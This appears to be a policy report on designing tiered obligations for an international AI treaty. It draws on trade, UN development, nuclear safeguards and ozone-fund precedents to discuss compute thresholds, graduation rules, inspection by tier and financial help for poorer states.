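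The country can report that it has passed 3.25 percent, or any other member can ask the Secretariat to calculate the share, as the United States did for Indian textiles in 2010. The second route is needed because many governments don't report. By late 2025, 113 WTO members, more than two thirds, had not submitted that year's subsidy notification, according to British figures cited by the United States.

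### Sorting duties one at a time

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, a WTO agreement on customs procedures in force since 2017, lets developing countries sort their duties instead of sorting the countries. Each one places every duty in one of three categories:

| Category | When the duty begins |
|---|---|
| A | when the agreement enters into force, or a year later for least developed countries |
| B | on a later date that the country sets |
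| C | on a later date, once the country has received help to build the capacity |

A country that expects to miss its own deadline gets a first extension automatically, without a vote, if it asks in advance. The extension can last up to 18 months, or three years for a least developed country. The country can also move a duty from B to C if it finds that it needs help.

Letting each country choose the category for each duty mostly removes the argument over graduation, because no country has to change its status. This works well for customs because a country that clears goods faster benefits even if its neighbours don't. An AI treaty could use the same method for duties such as setting up an incident-reporting office or training inspectors. Using it for a ban on uninspected training runs would be reckless, because the most lenient host could put the ban in category C and delay it until funding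 arrived.

### Leaving the UN's poorest group

The UN's list of least developed countries has the most elaborate graduation rule. Every three years, a committee of experts reviews the list using three tests, which cover income per head, health and education, and vulnerability to shocks. To leave, a country normally has to pass two of the tests at two successive reviews, although a high enough income is sufficient on its own. The committee then recommends graduation to the UN's Economic and Social Council, the General Assembly takes the final step, and the country usually gets three years to prepare.

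Three countries were due to leave on 24 November 2026, but only Laos did. On 29 October the General Assembly gave Bangladesh and Nepal until 24 November 2029. Bangladesh had better scores than Laos on every test in the 2024 review, according to figures in The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries* and Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment*:

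| | Needed to leave | Laos | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | at least $1,306 | $2,503 | $2,684 |
| Health and education index | at least 66 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| Vulnerability index | at most 32 | 29.8 | 21.9 |

Bangladesh had more to lose from graduation than Laos did. Ajker Patrika reports that 73 percent of Bangladeshi exports benefit from preferences for least developed countries, and that exporters could face an average tariff of 12.5 percent without them. Many Lao goods will keep duty-free access to Asian markets under other agreements.

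Politics also mattered. In September 2025 an adviser to Bangladesh's interim government asked whether there was any acceptable reason for a delay and said the country was better placed than Nepal or Laos, according to Prothom Alo's *UN letter to Bangladesh, preparation progressed to be informed by October*. Business leaders wanted five or six more years. An elected government took office in February 2026 and within days asked for three more years.

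The UN committee acknowledged that its rules did not recognise a change of government as grounds for delay, but thought Bangladesh's case deserved consideration anyway. Nepal made a similar request in May, partly because of slow progress on its own transition plan, according to The Hans India's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029*. Granting extra time for poor preparation gives governments less reason to prepare.

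No country opposed the two extensions, according to *Bangladesh's LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029* reports that the committee wanted the extra time tied to concrete reforms with deadlines, and that Bangladesh must report on its progress. But Bangladesh had already received two extra years because of the pandemic. It first passed all three tests in 2018, so it will have waited eleven years if it graduates in 2029.

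Even then the effects will be gradual. The EU could keep giving Bangladesh duty-free access for three more years, into 2032, according to Textalks' *UN Extends Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation to 2029* (2026). This generosity is reasonable in development policy, where the main drawbacks of delay are that richer countries collect less in tariffs and other poor exporters face more competition. Laos was only the ninth country to leave the UN's list of least developed countries since it was created in 1971.

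### Why states resist, and what has moved them

States resist graduation partly because the losses are immediate and fall on people who can organise, such as Bangladesh's garment manufacturers, while the benefits of fairer rules are spread across many countries. India instead argues at the WTO that special treatment was part of what other members gave in return for its agreement to the rules, so removing that treatment without compensation would reopen the deal.

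There is also a collective reason. Ravi (2026), in *India's WTO moment is now*, warns that a separate category for emerging economies could divide developing countries and weaken their bargaining power. He therefore suggests that each emerging economy voluntarily give up as many benefits as it is comfortable giving up, and that India go first. This avoids a dispute over rank, but the states with the most to give up can decide that they are comfortable giving up very little.

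The precedents suggest several ways around this resistance. One is to agree on how to calculate the threshold while most of the affected states are still far from it, as in the subsidies agreement. Another is to make the loss gradual, as the EU does with its tariffs. Rewards from outside the treaty can also help. Brazil wanted to join the OECD, and the countries that moved to the heavier tier of the ozone treaty were joining the European Union or had just joined.

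The fourth way is the most relevant to China. It lets a state keep its label and its existing benefits while accepting full duties in new agreements. An AI treaty would be a new agreement, so China could join the top tier and remain a developing country at the WTO and in the climate talks. It would give up much less this way than through a general change of status. China's 2025 announcement does not commit it to do this outside the WTO, but Chinese diplomats could use the same approach again.

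An AI treaty could also reward a state for moving up a tier by giving it a vote on the council that adjusts the thresholds. The reward would have to be modest, because states would hurry to qualify if the tier with heavier obligations also let them do work forbidden to others.

### What can happen in six years

Delay costs more in AI than in trade because the quantity that matters can grow so fast. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models had been growing four to five times a year. At fivefold growth,

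increase during a delay of *t* years = 5ᵗ

Suppose a treaty reviews its tiers every three years and then gives a state three years to prepare for its new duties. A state that crosses the threshold just after a review waits up to six years before those duties apply. If its largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP at the start and that figure grew fivefold each year, it could reach about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end.

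The WTO's two subsidy tests take somewhat less than six years, but leaving the UN's list can take much longer:

| Rule | Time from first crossing to new duties | Increase at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 income test, with the 2009–2011 figures published in July 2013 | 4½ years | about 1,400 |
| 3.25 percent test, most developing countries | at least 4 years | 625 |
| Least developed countries, two reviews and three years' preparation | up to 9 years | about 2 million |
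| Bangladesh, if it leaves in 2029 | 11 years | about 49 million |

These figures illustrate a risk in the procedures. They are not a forecast, because growth at the frontier will very likely slow before any training run reaches 15,625 times the estimated size of Grok 3's. A run that large would take 100,000 H100s about 5,000 years. But even if training compute only doubled every year, it would grow 64-fold in six years.

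The formula may be too mild for newcomers. A country that buys a large cluster can go from training runs of 10²² FLOP to 10²⁶ in one step, a 10,000-fold increase in less than a year, because other countries have already developed the chips and training methods. The Memphis cluster is a better example of the problem drafters need to solve than a smooth growth curve.

Drafters can also turn the formula around. If they decide how far a state may grow past the threshold before its duties begin, the longest acceptable delay is

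*t* = log(acceptable increase) ÷ log(annual growth)

At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months and a doubling about five, so reviews every three years are too infrequent to meet either target.

### Automatic triggers and objections

The most direct way to save time is to reverse the default, so that a state above the threshold moves up unless a large majority of the other parties objects. If a technical body counted chips every quarter and the parties had 30 days to object, a state would move up at most about four months after crossing the threshold. Fivefold yearly growth amounts to growth by a factor of about 1.7 over four months.

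The state should also be able to object, for instance by showing that 15,000 of its chips are broken. The treaty has to say whether the state's new duties wait until someone has checked the objection. Under the EU's AI Act, duties apply in the meantime, which removes the incentive to object only to gain time. A treaty could do the same for reporting, which is easy to start and stop.

With an automatic rule, however, errors take effect quickly. The subsidies agreement had a three-year wait partly so that one good year would not remove a country like Guyana, and a single quarterly count has no such protection. An automatic rule also needs good data, and the WTO's experience with missing notifications suggests that the technical body will need sales records or other evidence that does not come from the state it is counting. Parliaments would also have to ratify duties without knowing when those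 duties might begin, which is probably harder to accept for a country that expects to grow.

### Duties that begin with a plan

A treaty could let inspectors start work before the chips arrive by making states register any data centre project above the threshold when the developer signs the electricity contract. The IAEA has asked states since the early 1990s to provide design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Waiting until a facility is finished can delay stricter safeguards. Saudi Arabia kept its lighter nuclear safeguards until the end of 2024, although work on its first reactor had begun years earlier.

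Basing duties on announced projects is the only remedy that can make them start before the first chips do, so that inspectors are present on the day the chips begin running. It is more expensive than it seems, because many announced projects shrink or never happen, and a government whose project collapsed would have hired inspectors with nothing to inspect. Early duties would have made sense for the AI campus that companies announced in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The campus would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, and even its first stage of 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the total, could run roughly 140,000 H100s.

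Developers could avoid a duty based on announced plans by splitting a project into stages below the threshold or keeping it secret. Such a duty also misses existing clusters that a company switches from serving customers to training. The announcement should therefore trigger only registration and the sharing of plans, and the more expensive duties should begin with the power connection or the first shipment of chips. Chip counts would still be needed to detect everything that nobody announced.

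### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Automatic triggers and early registration apply a threshold faster, but the threshold can still go out of date. To prevent this, a treaty can define it as a share of the frontier, such as a tenth of the largest training run. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, this covers every state whose developers are less than about 17 months behind the leader. A state that keeps pace stays in the tier and one that catches up enters it, without the parties having to vote on a new number.

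This suits a treaty meant to regulate the leaders, but the size of the largest run is often secret, as it was when GPT-4 and Grok 3 were complete but not yet public. Like any indexed threshold, it also lets a state drop out of the heavier tier just because others have trained larger models. If the largest run grew from 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a state with a run of 2 × 10²⁶ would go from twice the threshold to less than half of it.

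A treaty against a specific danger needs the threshold to fall, because the danger takes less computation each year. The parties could fix the decline in advance. With a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents and a guess that efficiency triples every year, the schedule would be

100,000 → 33,000 → 11,000 → 3,700 after three years

The parties would review the schedule each year, but it would continue to apply if they could not agree on changes. This would prevent a deadlock from keeping states in the same tiers indefinitely. Deadlock is why the climate treaty's lists of countries lasted so long.

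However, the schedule depends heavily on a guess about efficiency. It divides the threshold by 27 over three years, while Epoch AI's range of estimates implies dividing it by anywhere from 6 to 149. If efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the treaty would burden states unnecessarily. Even an accurate schedule would eventually put many countries with a few thousand chips in the heavier tier, and the treaty would need more inspectors to cover them.

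The parties could use both kinds of threshold and place a state in the heavier tier if it crossed either. The tier would then include a state near the leader even if the fixed threshold was set too high, and a state far behind the leader if it had enough chips to be dangerous. This combination is the safest, but it also produces the largest tier and the most disputes over data.

### Entering at one line and leaving at another

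A state near a single threshold can move back and forth between tiers. If its quarterly counts are 98,000, 103,000, 99,000 and 104,000 chips, it changes tier three times in nine months. It could also switch off a few thousand chips before each count to stay below the threshold, as some banks reduce their activities at the end of the year.

Separate thresholds for entry and exit prevent this. In the 2024 review of the UN's list, a country could join with an income of $1,088 per head or less but needed at least $1,306 to leave, so a small change in income would not reverse its status. An AI treaty could put a state in the heavier tier at 100,000 chips and let it leave only after two years below 50,000. The state in the example would then move up once and stay there.

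The waiting period also solves a problem in the ozone treaty, which let countries qualify for lighter duties just by complying. A state that said it had dismantled its chips would remain under the heavier inspection regime for two more years, giving inspectors time to find out where the chips went.

The drawback is that states with the same number of chips can have different obligations. If two countries each have 70,000 chips, one may be in the heavier tier because it once had 110,000, while the other is in the lighter tier. The first country might reasonably resent this. It also has little reason to cut its stock from 110,000 to 70,000, since its obligations would stay the same. Lighter reporting below 75,000 chips would reward partial reductions, although the parties would have to negotiate each additional step.

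Under these rules, states would move up quickly and down slowly. Quarterly counts, a 30-day objection period and a three-month phase-in would bring the longest delay to about seven months, enough time for a 2.6-fold increase if growth is fivefold a year. The United States and China would be little affected if the treaty placed them in the top tier from the start. The burden would fall on countries that plan to build large data centres but don't yet have the staff to inspect them. These countries would have good reason to ask for help before signing.

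## Verification and reporting that differ by tier

A country with light duties under an AI treaty may still need close inspection. Suppose Chile's only obligation is not to host a large training run without inspection. Chile could comply with almost no effort, but the other parties would find this hard to check, because inspectors would have to confirm that no large computing cluster exists anywhere in the country. The United States would have far more obligations, but inspectors would at least know which buildings to visit.

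Drafters have to decide which parties will have more obligations and, separately, which parties to check more closely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed both burdens on the states without nuclear weapons.

### The classes of nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has several kinds of safeguards agreement, which give its inspectors different rights. Most of the numbers below are from the agency's statement for 2025, as the Egyptian news site elbalad.news reported them. The number of small quantities protocols is from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

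| Agreement | States | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 182 | all nuclear material in the state |
| with an Additional Protocol | 138 of these | also places and activities without declared material |
| with a small quantities protocol | 99 of these in June 2025 | less, and almost nothing under the original text |
| Item-specific | 3 (India, Israel, Pakistan) | only the listed facilities and material |
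| Voluntary offer | 5 (the recognised nuclear powers) | facilities that the state offers and the IAEA selects |

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and inspectors compare them with what they find. Inspectors also leave surveillance cameras in place, along with seals that show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. In 2025 the IAEA had nearly 1,400 cameras in place and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

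For its first two decades, this system mostly checked what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they already visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it also declares sites such as uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice to look for traces of undeclared work.

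If a state has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can try to conclude that all of the state's nuclear material, including any it might have hidden, is in peaceful use (the "broader conclusion"). For 2025, the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 states with the protocol. For the other 63, it could conclude only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use.

The broader conclusion lets the agency inspect declared plants less often, because material from them would be hard to turn into a weapon without a secret plant to process it. Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the United Arab Emirates has received this conclusion four years running. Countries that are open about all their nuclear activities thus get lighter routine checks, and an AI treaty could offer a similar incentive.

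The voluntary offers began as a concession to commercial rivals. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not America's. In 1967, President Johnson promised to open American facilities to inspection too, except those with direct significance for national security, and the other four nuclear powers later made their own offers. For 2024, the IAEA concluded only that safeguarded material in "selected facilities" in these states had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allowed.

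### The class for states with very little

The small quantities protocol is the nearest nuclear equivalent of a light tier for countries without large clusters. To qualify, a state must have no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor, and its total holdings must stay below these limits:

- 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, counted by a weighted formula;
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium, together with uranium only slightly depleted;
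- 20 tonnes of more heavily depleted uranium;
- 20 tonnes of thorium.

Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, so 2 kilograms at 90 percent count as 1.8 kilograms and break the limit. Below 20 percent the formula is

counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment²

A hundred kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent therefore count as 100 × 5 × 0.04², or 0.8 kilograms, so a state with no other nuclear material could keep that fuel and still qualify.

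The original standard text of the small quantities protocol, from 1974, suspended most of the reporting and all of the inspections. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022), in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, point out that the IAEA therefore couldn't verify whether a state qualified. It granted the protocol as long as it had no information casting doubt on the state's eligibility. The limit for natural uranium was ten tonnes, an amount from which the agency itself estimates a state might be able to make a bomb.

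Under the original text, a state that decided to build a reactor also did not have to tell the agency until six months before nuclear material entered it, as the Arms Control Association explained in 2005.

In June 2005 the IAEA's governing board agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the system. Saudi Arabia signed one three days after the meeting opened. The agency was then investigating Saudi Arabia as a possible customer of the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear official, according to *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* (2005). The old text of the protocol gave the agency no right to inspect, which was a problem whether or not Saudi Arabia was hiding anything.

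The board considered abolishing the class, but decided on 20 September 2005 to keep it under stricter terms. The new text required a full initial report and early information about planned facilities, and restored the right to inspect, according to UN News' *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material*. A state with a planned facility no longer qualified.

However, the board couldn't impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Each had to agree to the change. Most eventually did, but 15 states still had the old text at the end of 2024 and 11 a year later. The IAEA has stopped drawing any conclusion about these states. This embarrasses them and is probably the strongest response available to the agency, but it doesn't give inspectors access.

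Saudi Arabia was the most important holdout. It was building a small research reactor and planning nuclear power, but had not accepted the new text in 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. It gave up its protocol in 2024, nineteen years after signing it, and now has the full duties of a comprehensive agreement. The system worked in that the change came before the reactor received its fuel, but the timing was up to the Saudi government.

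An AI treaty can avoid this if its lightest tier reduces paperwork but not rights of access, and if its original text says that a state leaves that tier as soon as it plans a large computing cluster.

### Setting inspection effort state by state

Two states with the same kind of agreement can receive very different numbers of inspections because the IAEA works out an approach for each state. It starts by listing the ways that state could obtain material for a bomb, which it calls acquisition paths. For example, the state might divert fuel from a declared reactor or build a secret enrichment plant.

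Analysts then estimate how long each path would take, based on standard times for a model secret plant and on the state's existing industry and knowledge. They class a path as near term if it would take up to two years, medium term if it would take between two and five, and long term if it would take more than five. Short paths and those that use the most sensitive material get higher detection goals. Staff turn these goals into targets for each step of the path and choose the inspections, cameras and satellite images to meet them.

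Russia led the objections to this method from about 2012. It argued that the IAEA might rely on intelligence from hostile governments and inspect states according to political favour. The agency replies that it considers each state's technical capability, its type of agreement and the conclusion the agency has already reached about it, and can therefore "differentiate between States without discrimination".

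That answer is fair in principle, since a country with an enrichment plant is closer to a bomb than one with a few hospital radiation sources, whatever anybody thinks of its government. But the agency keeps its analysis of each state confidential, so a government that suspects bias can't compare its own treatment with its neighbour's. The practical effect has been modest. In the first 45 states where the agency applied its latest version of the method, expected visits stayed the same or fell in almost all, with a limited increase in only a few.

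The stronger complaint is about which states the latest method leaves out. The agency has so far applied the method only to states that have an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion. It plans to include other states with comprehensive agreements next, and will consider the five nuclear powers after that. So the rule that more capability brings more scrutiny does not yet cover the states that have the weapons.

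Path analysis would suit AI, but the nuclear time categories would be useless. Take 10²⁶ FLOP as the target, with the chip speeds used above:

| Starting point | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s already installed | 1 month |
| an empty building with enough power, and 100,000 H100s on order | 5 months, at the speed of the Memphis cluster |
| 10,000 H100s and no more on order | 9½ months |

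The IAEA would classify all three as near term. The state with the empty building is also closer to the target than the state with 10,000 working chips, which is another reason to register projects before their chips arrive.

### One set of reporting rules for the climate

The 1992 climate convention had separate reporting systems for the states listed in its Annex I and for all other states. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement replaced them with one framework, under which parties report every two years on their emissions and their progress. Independent experts review the reports, but they may not penalize a country or judge whether its target is adequate.

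Developing countries can use easier versions of specific rules if they need them "in the light of their capacities". For example, a country normally has to report seven greenhouse gases, but a developing country that lacks the capacity may generally report three. It may also use data that is a year older and omit somewhat larger sources as insignificant. It must name each rule it has relaxed, explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will improve. Reviewers are not allowed to question whether it needed the flexibility.

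The least developed countries and small island states have more freedom, because they can decide whether and when to report at all.

The first reports were due by 31 December 2024. Somewhat fewer than half of the 195 parties had filed around that date, and the total passed 100 during 2025. China and the United States were among the early filers. The low count overstates noncompliance, since many of the countries that hadn't filed were poor or small enough to be allowed not to. But the United States left the agreement in January 2026, and a common framework can't oblige a country to report after it leaves.

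This system relaxes particular reporting rules for temporary reasons, and a country doesn't have to accept a lower rank to benefit. It would suit the less urgent parts of an AI treaty well. A small administration could file once a year instead of every quarter, or round its figures. But it should not be able to decide for itself whether to report a large cluster. Scientists can use other data to estimate what a missing climate report would have added to a global total, whereas a missing AI report might conceal the one site that matters.

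### Showing that there is nothing to inspect

Most countries would begin by declaring that they have no large cluster. A bare declaration would repeat the mistake of the 1974 protocol, so it needs details that others can check. Three kinds would help a lot: chip imports and exports, large electricity connections and who uses them, and data centres that the government has approved but that are not yet built.

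Trade records are the most useful of these because both the importing and the exporting country hold them. If Kenya declares no imports but sellers elsewhere declare shipping 12,000 chips to Nairobi, somebody has to explain the difference. Smuggled chips would escape this comparison, as would chips that a dealer bought for one country and resold in another.

Electricity connections can reveal only large sites. Judging by the Abu Dhabi campus, a 5-megawatt connection can supply about 3,500 H100s. These would need more than two years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a list of connections above 5 megawatts would be good evidence that a country isn't hosting frontier training. But the same chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days. The draft requires registration at 16 chips, which use about 23 kilowatts, too little to stand out on any national grid. To find clusters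 that small, Scher and colleagues rely on supply-chain tracking, whistleblowers, inspections and state intelligence. A lower threshold therefore makes it much harder for a country to show that it is complying.

Occasional random visits would be slow to catch cheating. If inspectors visited a random tenth of these countries each year and always found any hidden cluster there, a country with one would have a 10 percent chance of being caught in the first year and about a 41 percent chance over five years. Since a training run may take only a month, inspectors should choose most visits based on warning signs in the records, and make a few at random to keep every country careful.

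These rules should place a tolerable burden on a small state, because its customs service and electricity companies already have most of the data and one official could assemble it part-time. Even that much staff time can be scarce, though. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2016) observes that the people who handle safeguards in these countries often have other jobs, such as radiation safety. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, only four states without nuclear weapons had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. The cause is more likely to be weak administration than secret reactors. An AI inspectorate should expect similar gaps, and if a state like Guinea files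 a form late, it should call the government before treating the delay as a violation.

### Hosts of foreign-owned chips

A country that hosts large data centres for foreign companies has to show where the chips are and who is using them. The count can follow the method that nuclear inspectors use for uranium:

missing chips = opening stock + arrivals − departures − confirmed scrap − chips counted

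Suppose a host starts the year with 40,000 H100s, imports 30,000, exports 5,000 and scraps 1,000. It should have 64,000. If inspectors count 61,000, 3,000 are missing. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in ten days but would need more than two and a half years for 10²⁶. The same discrepancy would therefore be an emergency under the MIRI limits but a minor accounting problem under a treaty about frontier models.

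Counting chips doesn't show how they are used, so the host's declaration should also name the owner and operator of each site, and any customer that rents more than, say, 1,000 chips at once. The inspectorate could compare these records with what the customer reports to its home state. If a Canadian developer reported one run in Malaysia and the Malaysian operator's records showed three, the inspectorate would know whom to ask about the other two.

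Operators would object to disclosing their customer lists, which are valuable. The inspectorate could keep each customer's name confidential and show it only to that customer's home government, which would already be entitled to know. It should not let the host withhold names altogether, since a developer trying to avoid the rules would hide its identity behind several shell companies.

### What a frontier state would open

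A state with frontier developers would have to do all of this and also give notice before each large training run. The schedule below uses illustrative numbers to show how the declarations could build on each other.

| | No large cluster | Host of foreign-owned chips | Frontier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First declaration | chip trade, large power connections, planned data centres | also each site's chips, owner and operator | also each frontier developer and its runs in progress |
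| Updates | yearly, and before any large project | quarterly, with customers above 1,000 chips | quarterly, with notice of each run above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Inspection | short notice, when records conflict, plus a few random visits | regular chip counts and checks of usage records | continuous monitoring of the largest sites, checks of training records, safety tests |
| May stay closed | most other sites | customers' data and models | model parameters, source code, details of training methods |

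The leaders will decide whether to sign based on the last row. A frontier model's parameters fit on a few hard drives, so a thief could copy the product of an enormous investment. Training methods are even easier to steal, because an inspector can remember them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own agreement risks leaking sensitive information. Their draft would require more disclosure than this schedule, because developers would have to hand over code for monitored runs.

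Inspectors can learn a good deal without seeing these secrets. Power meters and network equipment can show whether chips are probably training a model or just answering users, because the two tasks need different patterns of communication between chips. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check, in which chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model during training and the developer would later have to show a training history that produced those fingerprints. Inspectors could rerun small samples of that history on a computer that both sides trusted, inside the developer's building. Nobody has used such a system between rival governments, and a state might find ways to cheat it. Until it works, the two leading powers would have to accept either some leakage of secrets or weaker assurance that the other is complying.

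Safety tests are harder to combine with secrecy because the results themselves can be sensitive. As a compromise, each leading power could test its own models under an agreed method and report only whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, while foreign inspectors watched the procedure. A government could still help its own companies pass.

Military clusters pose the worst problem. The nuclear powers can leave sites out of their voluntary safeguards offers. If a frontier state could similarly exclude any site by calling it military, it could move a forbidden training run there. The treaty could let militaries cover their equipment and withhold their data, but it would have to count their chips.

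### Whether the strongest would be the least inspected

The states leading in AI could end up with the lightest inspection, as the nuclear-armed states did, and nothing in the technology prevents this. They have the most secrets and the most bargaining power, and they could easily present their exemption as a security measure. A cap on inspections per country, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would also favor them.

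Close inspection also depends on the inspected state's continued consent. Iran has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but in June 2026 the IAEA's board recorded that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year. If inspectors can lose access to a middle-sized state that the Security Council has repeatedly sanctioned, they could certainly lose access to China or the United States.

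The strongest states have accepted intrusive inspection when it was mutual. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases, including counts of the warheads on individual missiles. Neither would have let the IAEA do this, but each accepted the other's inspectors because it wanted to see the other's missiles more than it wanted to hide its own. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so mutual interest does not guarantee that inspections will continue.

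The same motive could work between the United States and China, whose governments have more reason to inspect each other's data centres than Chile's. But in a purely bilateral system, Chile would see none of the findings and would have to trust two governments that might both prefer to overlook something. An international inspectorate could reduce this problem by sending a few of its own staff on each mutual inspection and publishing whether they could finish their work.

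Lower-tier states also have one form of leverage before they sign. They could insist that their own duty to admit inspectors begins only after inspectors have started work at the largest American and Chinese sites, and lapses if either country shuts them out. This would be risky because a quarrel between the United States and China could then end inspections everywhere. A safer version would suspend only routine visits and keep the declarations and the right to investigate a suspicious site.

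## Finance, technology and access for lower tiers

States in the lower tiers can also ask for something in return for signing. Poorer countries have often accepted restrictive treaties in exchange for money, technology or access to things they could not easily build alone. In stronger versions of this exchange, the help is a legal condition, so a poorer state's obligations depend partly on whether richer states have provided it.

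### What the ozone fund pays for

The Montreal Protocol originally offered developing countries a ten-year delay and only vague promises of help. China and India, which expected to need hundreds of millions of refrigerators, stayed out. In June 1990 the parties agreed in London to set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if other countries joined. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The money was probably not their only reason for joining, since the protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it.

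The parties wrote the exchange into the treaty through the amendment reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990). Article 10 now requires the fund to meet developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", which are roughly

incremental cost = cost of complying − cost of carrying on as before

Article 10A, on technology, requires every party to take "every practicable step" to transfer safe substitutes to developing countries on "fair and most favourable conditions". The same phrases appear in UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties* (1990), a proposal dated the day before the London meeting ended.

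Article 5(5) makes developing countries' capacity to comply depend on this money and technology. It does not let a country decide for itself that its duties have lapsed, but a country that has taken all practicable steps and still can't comply because the help was inadequate can notify the Secretariat. The parties must then discuss the case at their next meeting, and until they do, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country.

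Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the fund's Executive Committee. To pass, a proposal needs the support of two thirds of the members and a majority on each side.

The committee has detailed rules about what counts as an incremental cost. According to the Multilateral Fund (2025), a factory that stops using HFCs can claim for new equipment, patents and some of its higher running costs. A chemical plant that closes can claim lost profits and compensation for its workers. Most payments are capped. The cap for household refrigerators is $13.76 per kilogram of HFC, so a manufacturer that uses 20 tonnes a year can receive at most about $275,000. Factories built after a cut-off date (2020 for most countries) get nothing, which stops companies from building a plant in order to be paid for converting it.

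By mid-2025 the fund had approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects. These had eliminated about 499,000 tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals (weighted by the damage they do), slightly more than planned. That is roughly $9 per kilogram, although the total adds production to consumption and so counts some chemicals twice. Work on HFCs is at an early stage, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that developing countries' HFC consumption began to fall in 2023.

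In November 2026 the parties agreed to replenish the Multilateral Fund with $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year budget was $965 million, according to the Fund. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*, so the package covers 41 to 57 percent of it. The Secretariat calls the support adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short of needs. Donors had some reason to hold back, because the Fund had $594 million unspent in May 2025. But if the panel is right, some developing countries could soon have grounds to use the notification procedure.

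### Climate finance and the missing accounts

Article 4(7) of the climate convention similarly links developing countries' performance to the money they receive, but it has no notification procedure, and the parties have never agreed on exactly what counts as climate finance.

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and found that donors first met the goal in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. The charity Oxfam put the real value of the 2022 money at no more than $35 billion, about a third of the promised amount, partly because it counted only the subsidy in each loan rather than the whole loan. Nobody has the authority to decide which figure applies under Article 4(7), so countries use the condition mostly as an argument in negotiations.

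At Baku in November 2024, the parties set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, from public and private sources, with developed countries taking the lead. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, which the decision mentions only as a target for everyone to work towards. Reaching $300 billion from the 2022 level would require annual growth of about 7.6 percent.

The early signs are mixed. The Green Climate Fund approved a record $3.26 billion of projects in 2025, according to Devex's *Green Climate Fund hits record $3.26B in project finance for 2025*. That is about 1 percent of the Baku goal, though most climate finance goes through development banks and bilateral aid. Germany missed its €6 billion target that year, as Eckstein (2026) points out in *Multilateral climate funds*. At the climate conference of November 2026, the Adaptation Fund raised $50.2 million towards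 an annual target of at least $300 million, and the United States, Britain and France pledged nothing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*.

The ozone funding commitment was much easier to honour because it was small. The fund has approved around $130 million a year on average, for costs that an engineer can estimate factory by factory. An AI treaty's commitment should probably be closer to this than to a very large promise whose fulfilment nobody can measure.

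### The nuclear promise and the suppliers' club

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It sets no amount of funding and creates no fund, and a country's duty not to build nuclear weapons does not depend on receiving anything.

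Countries have still received a fair amount of nuclear assistance. The IAEA helps about 150 countries and territories in areas such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and groundwater management, mainly through a fund of roughly €100 million a year in voluntary contributions from members. Power reactors are mostly sold commercially. The United Arab Emirates promised the United States in 2009 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. South Korea then built four reactors there, which supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

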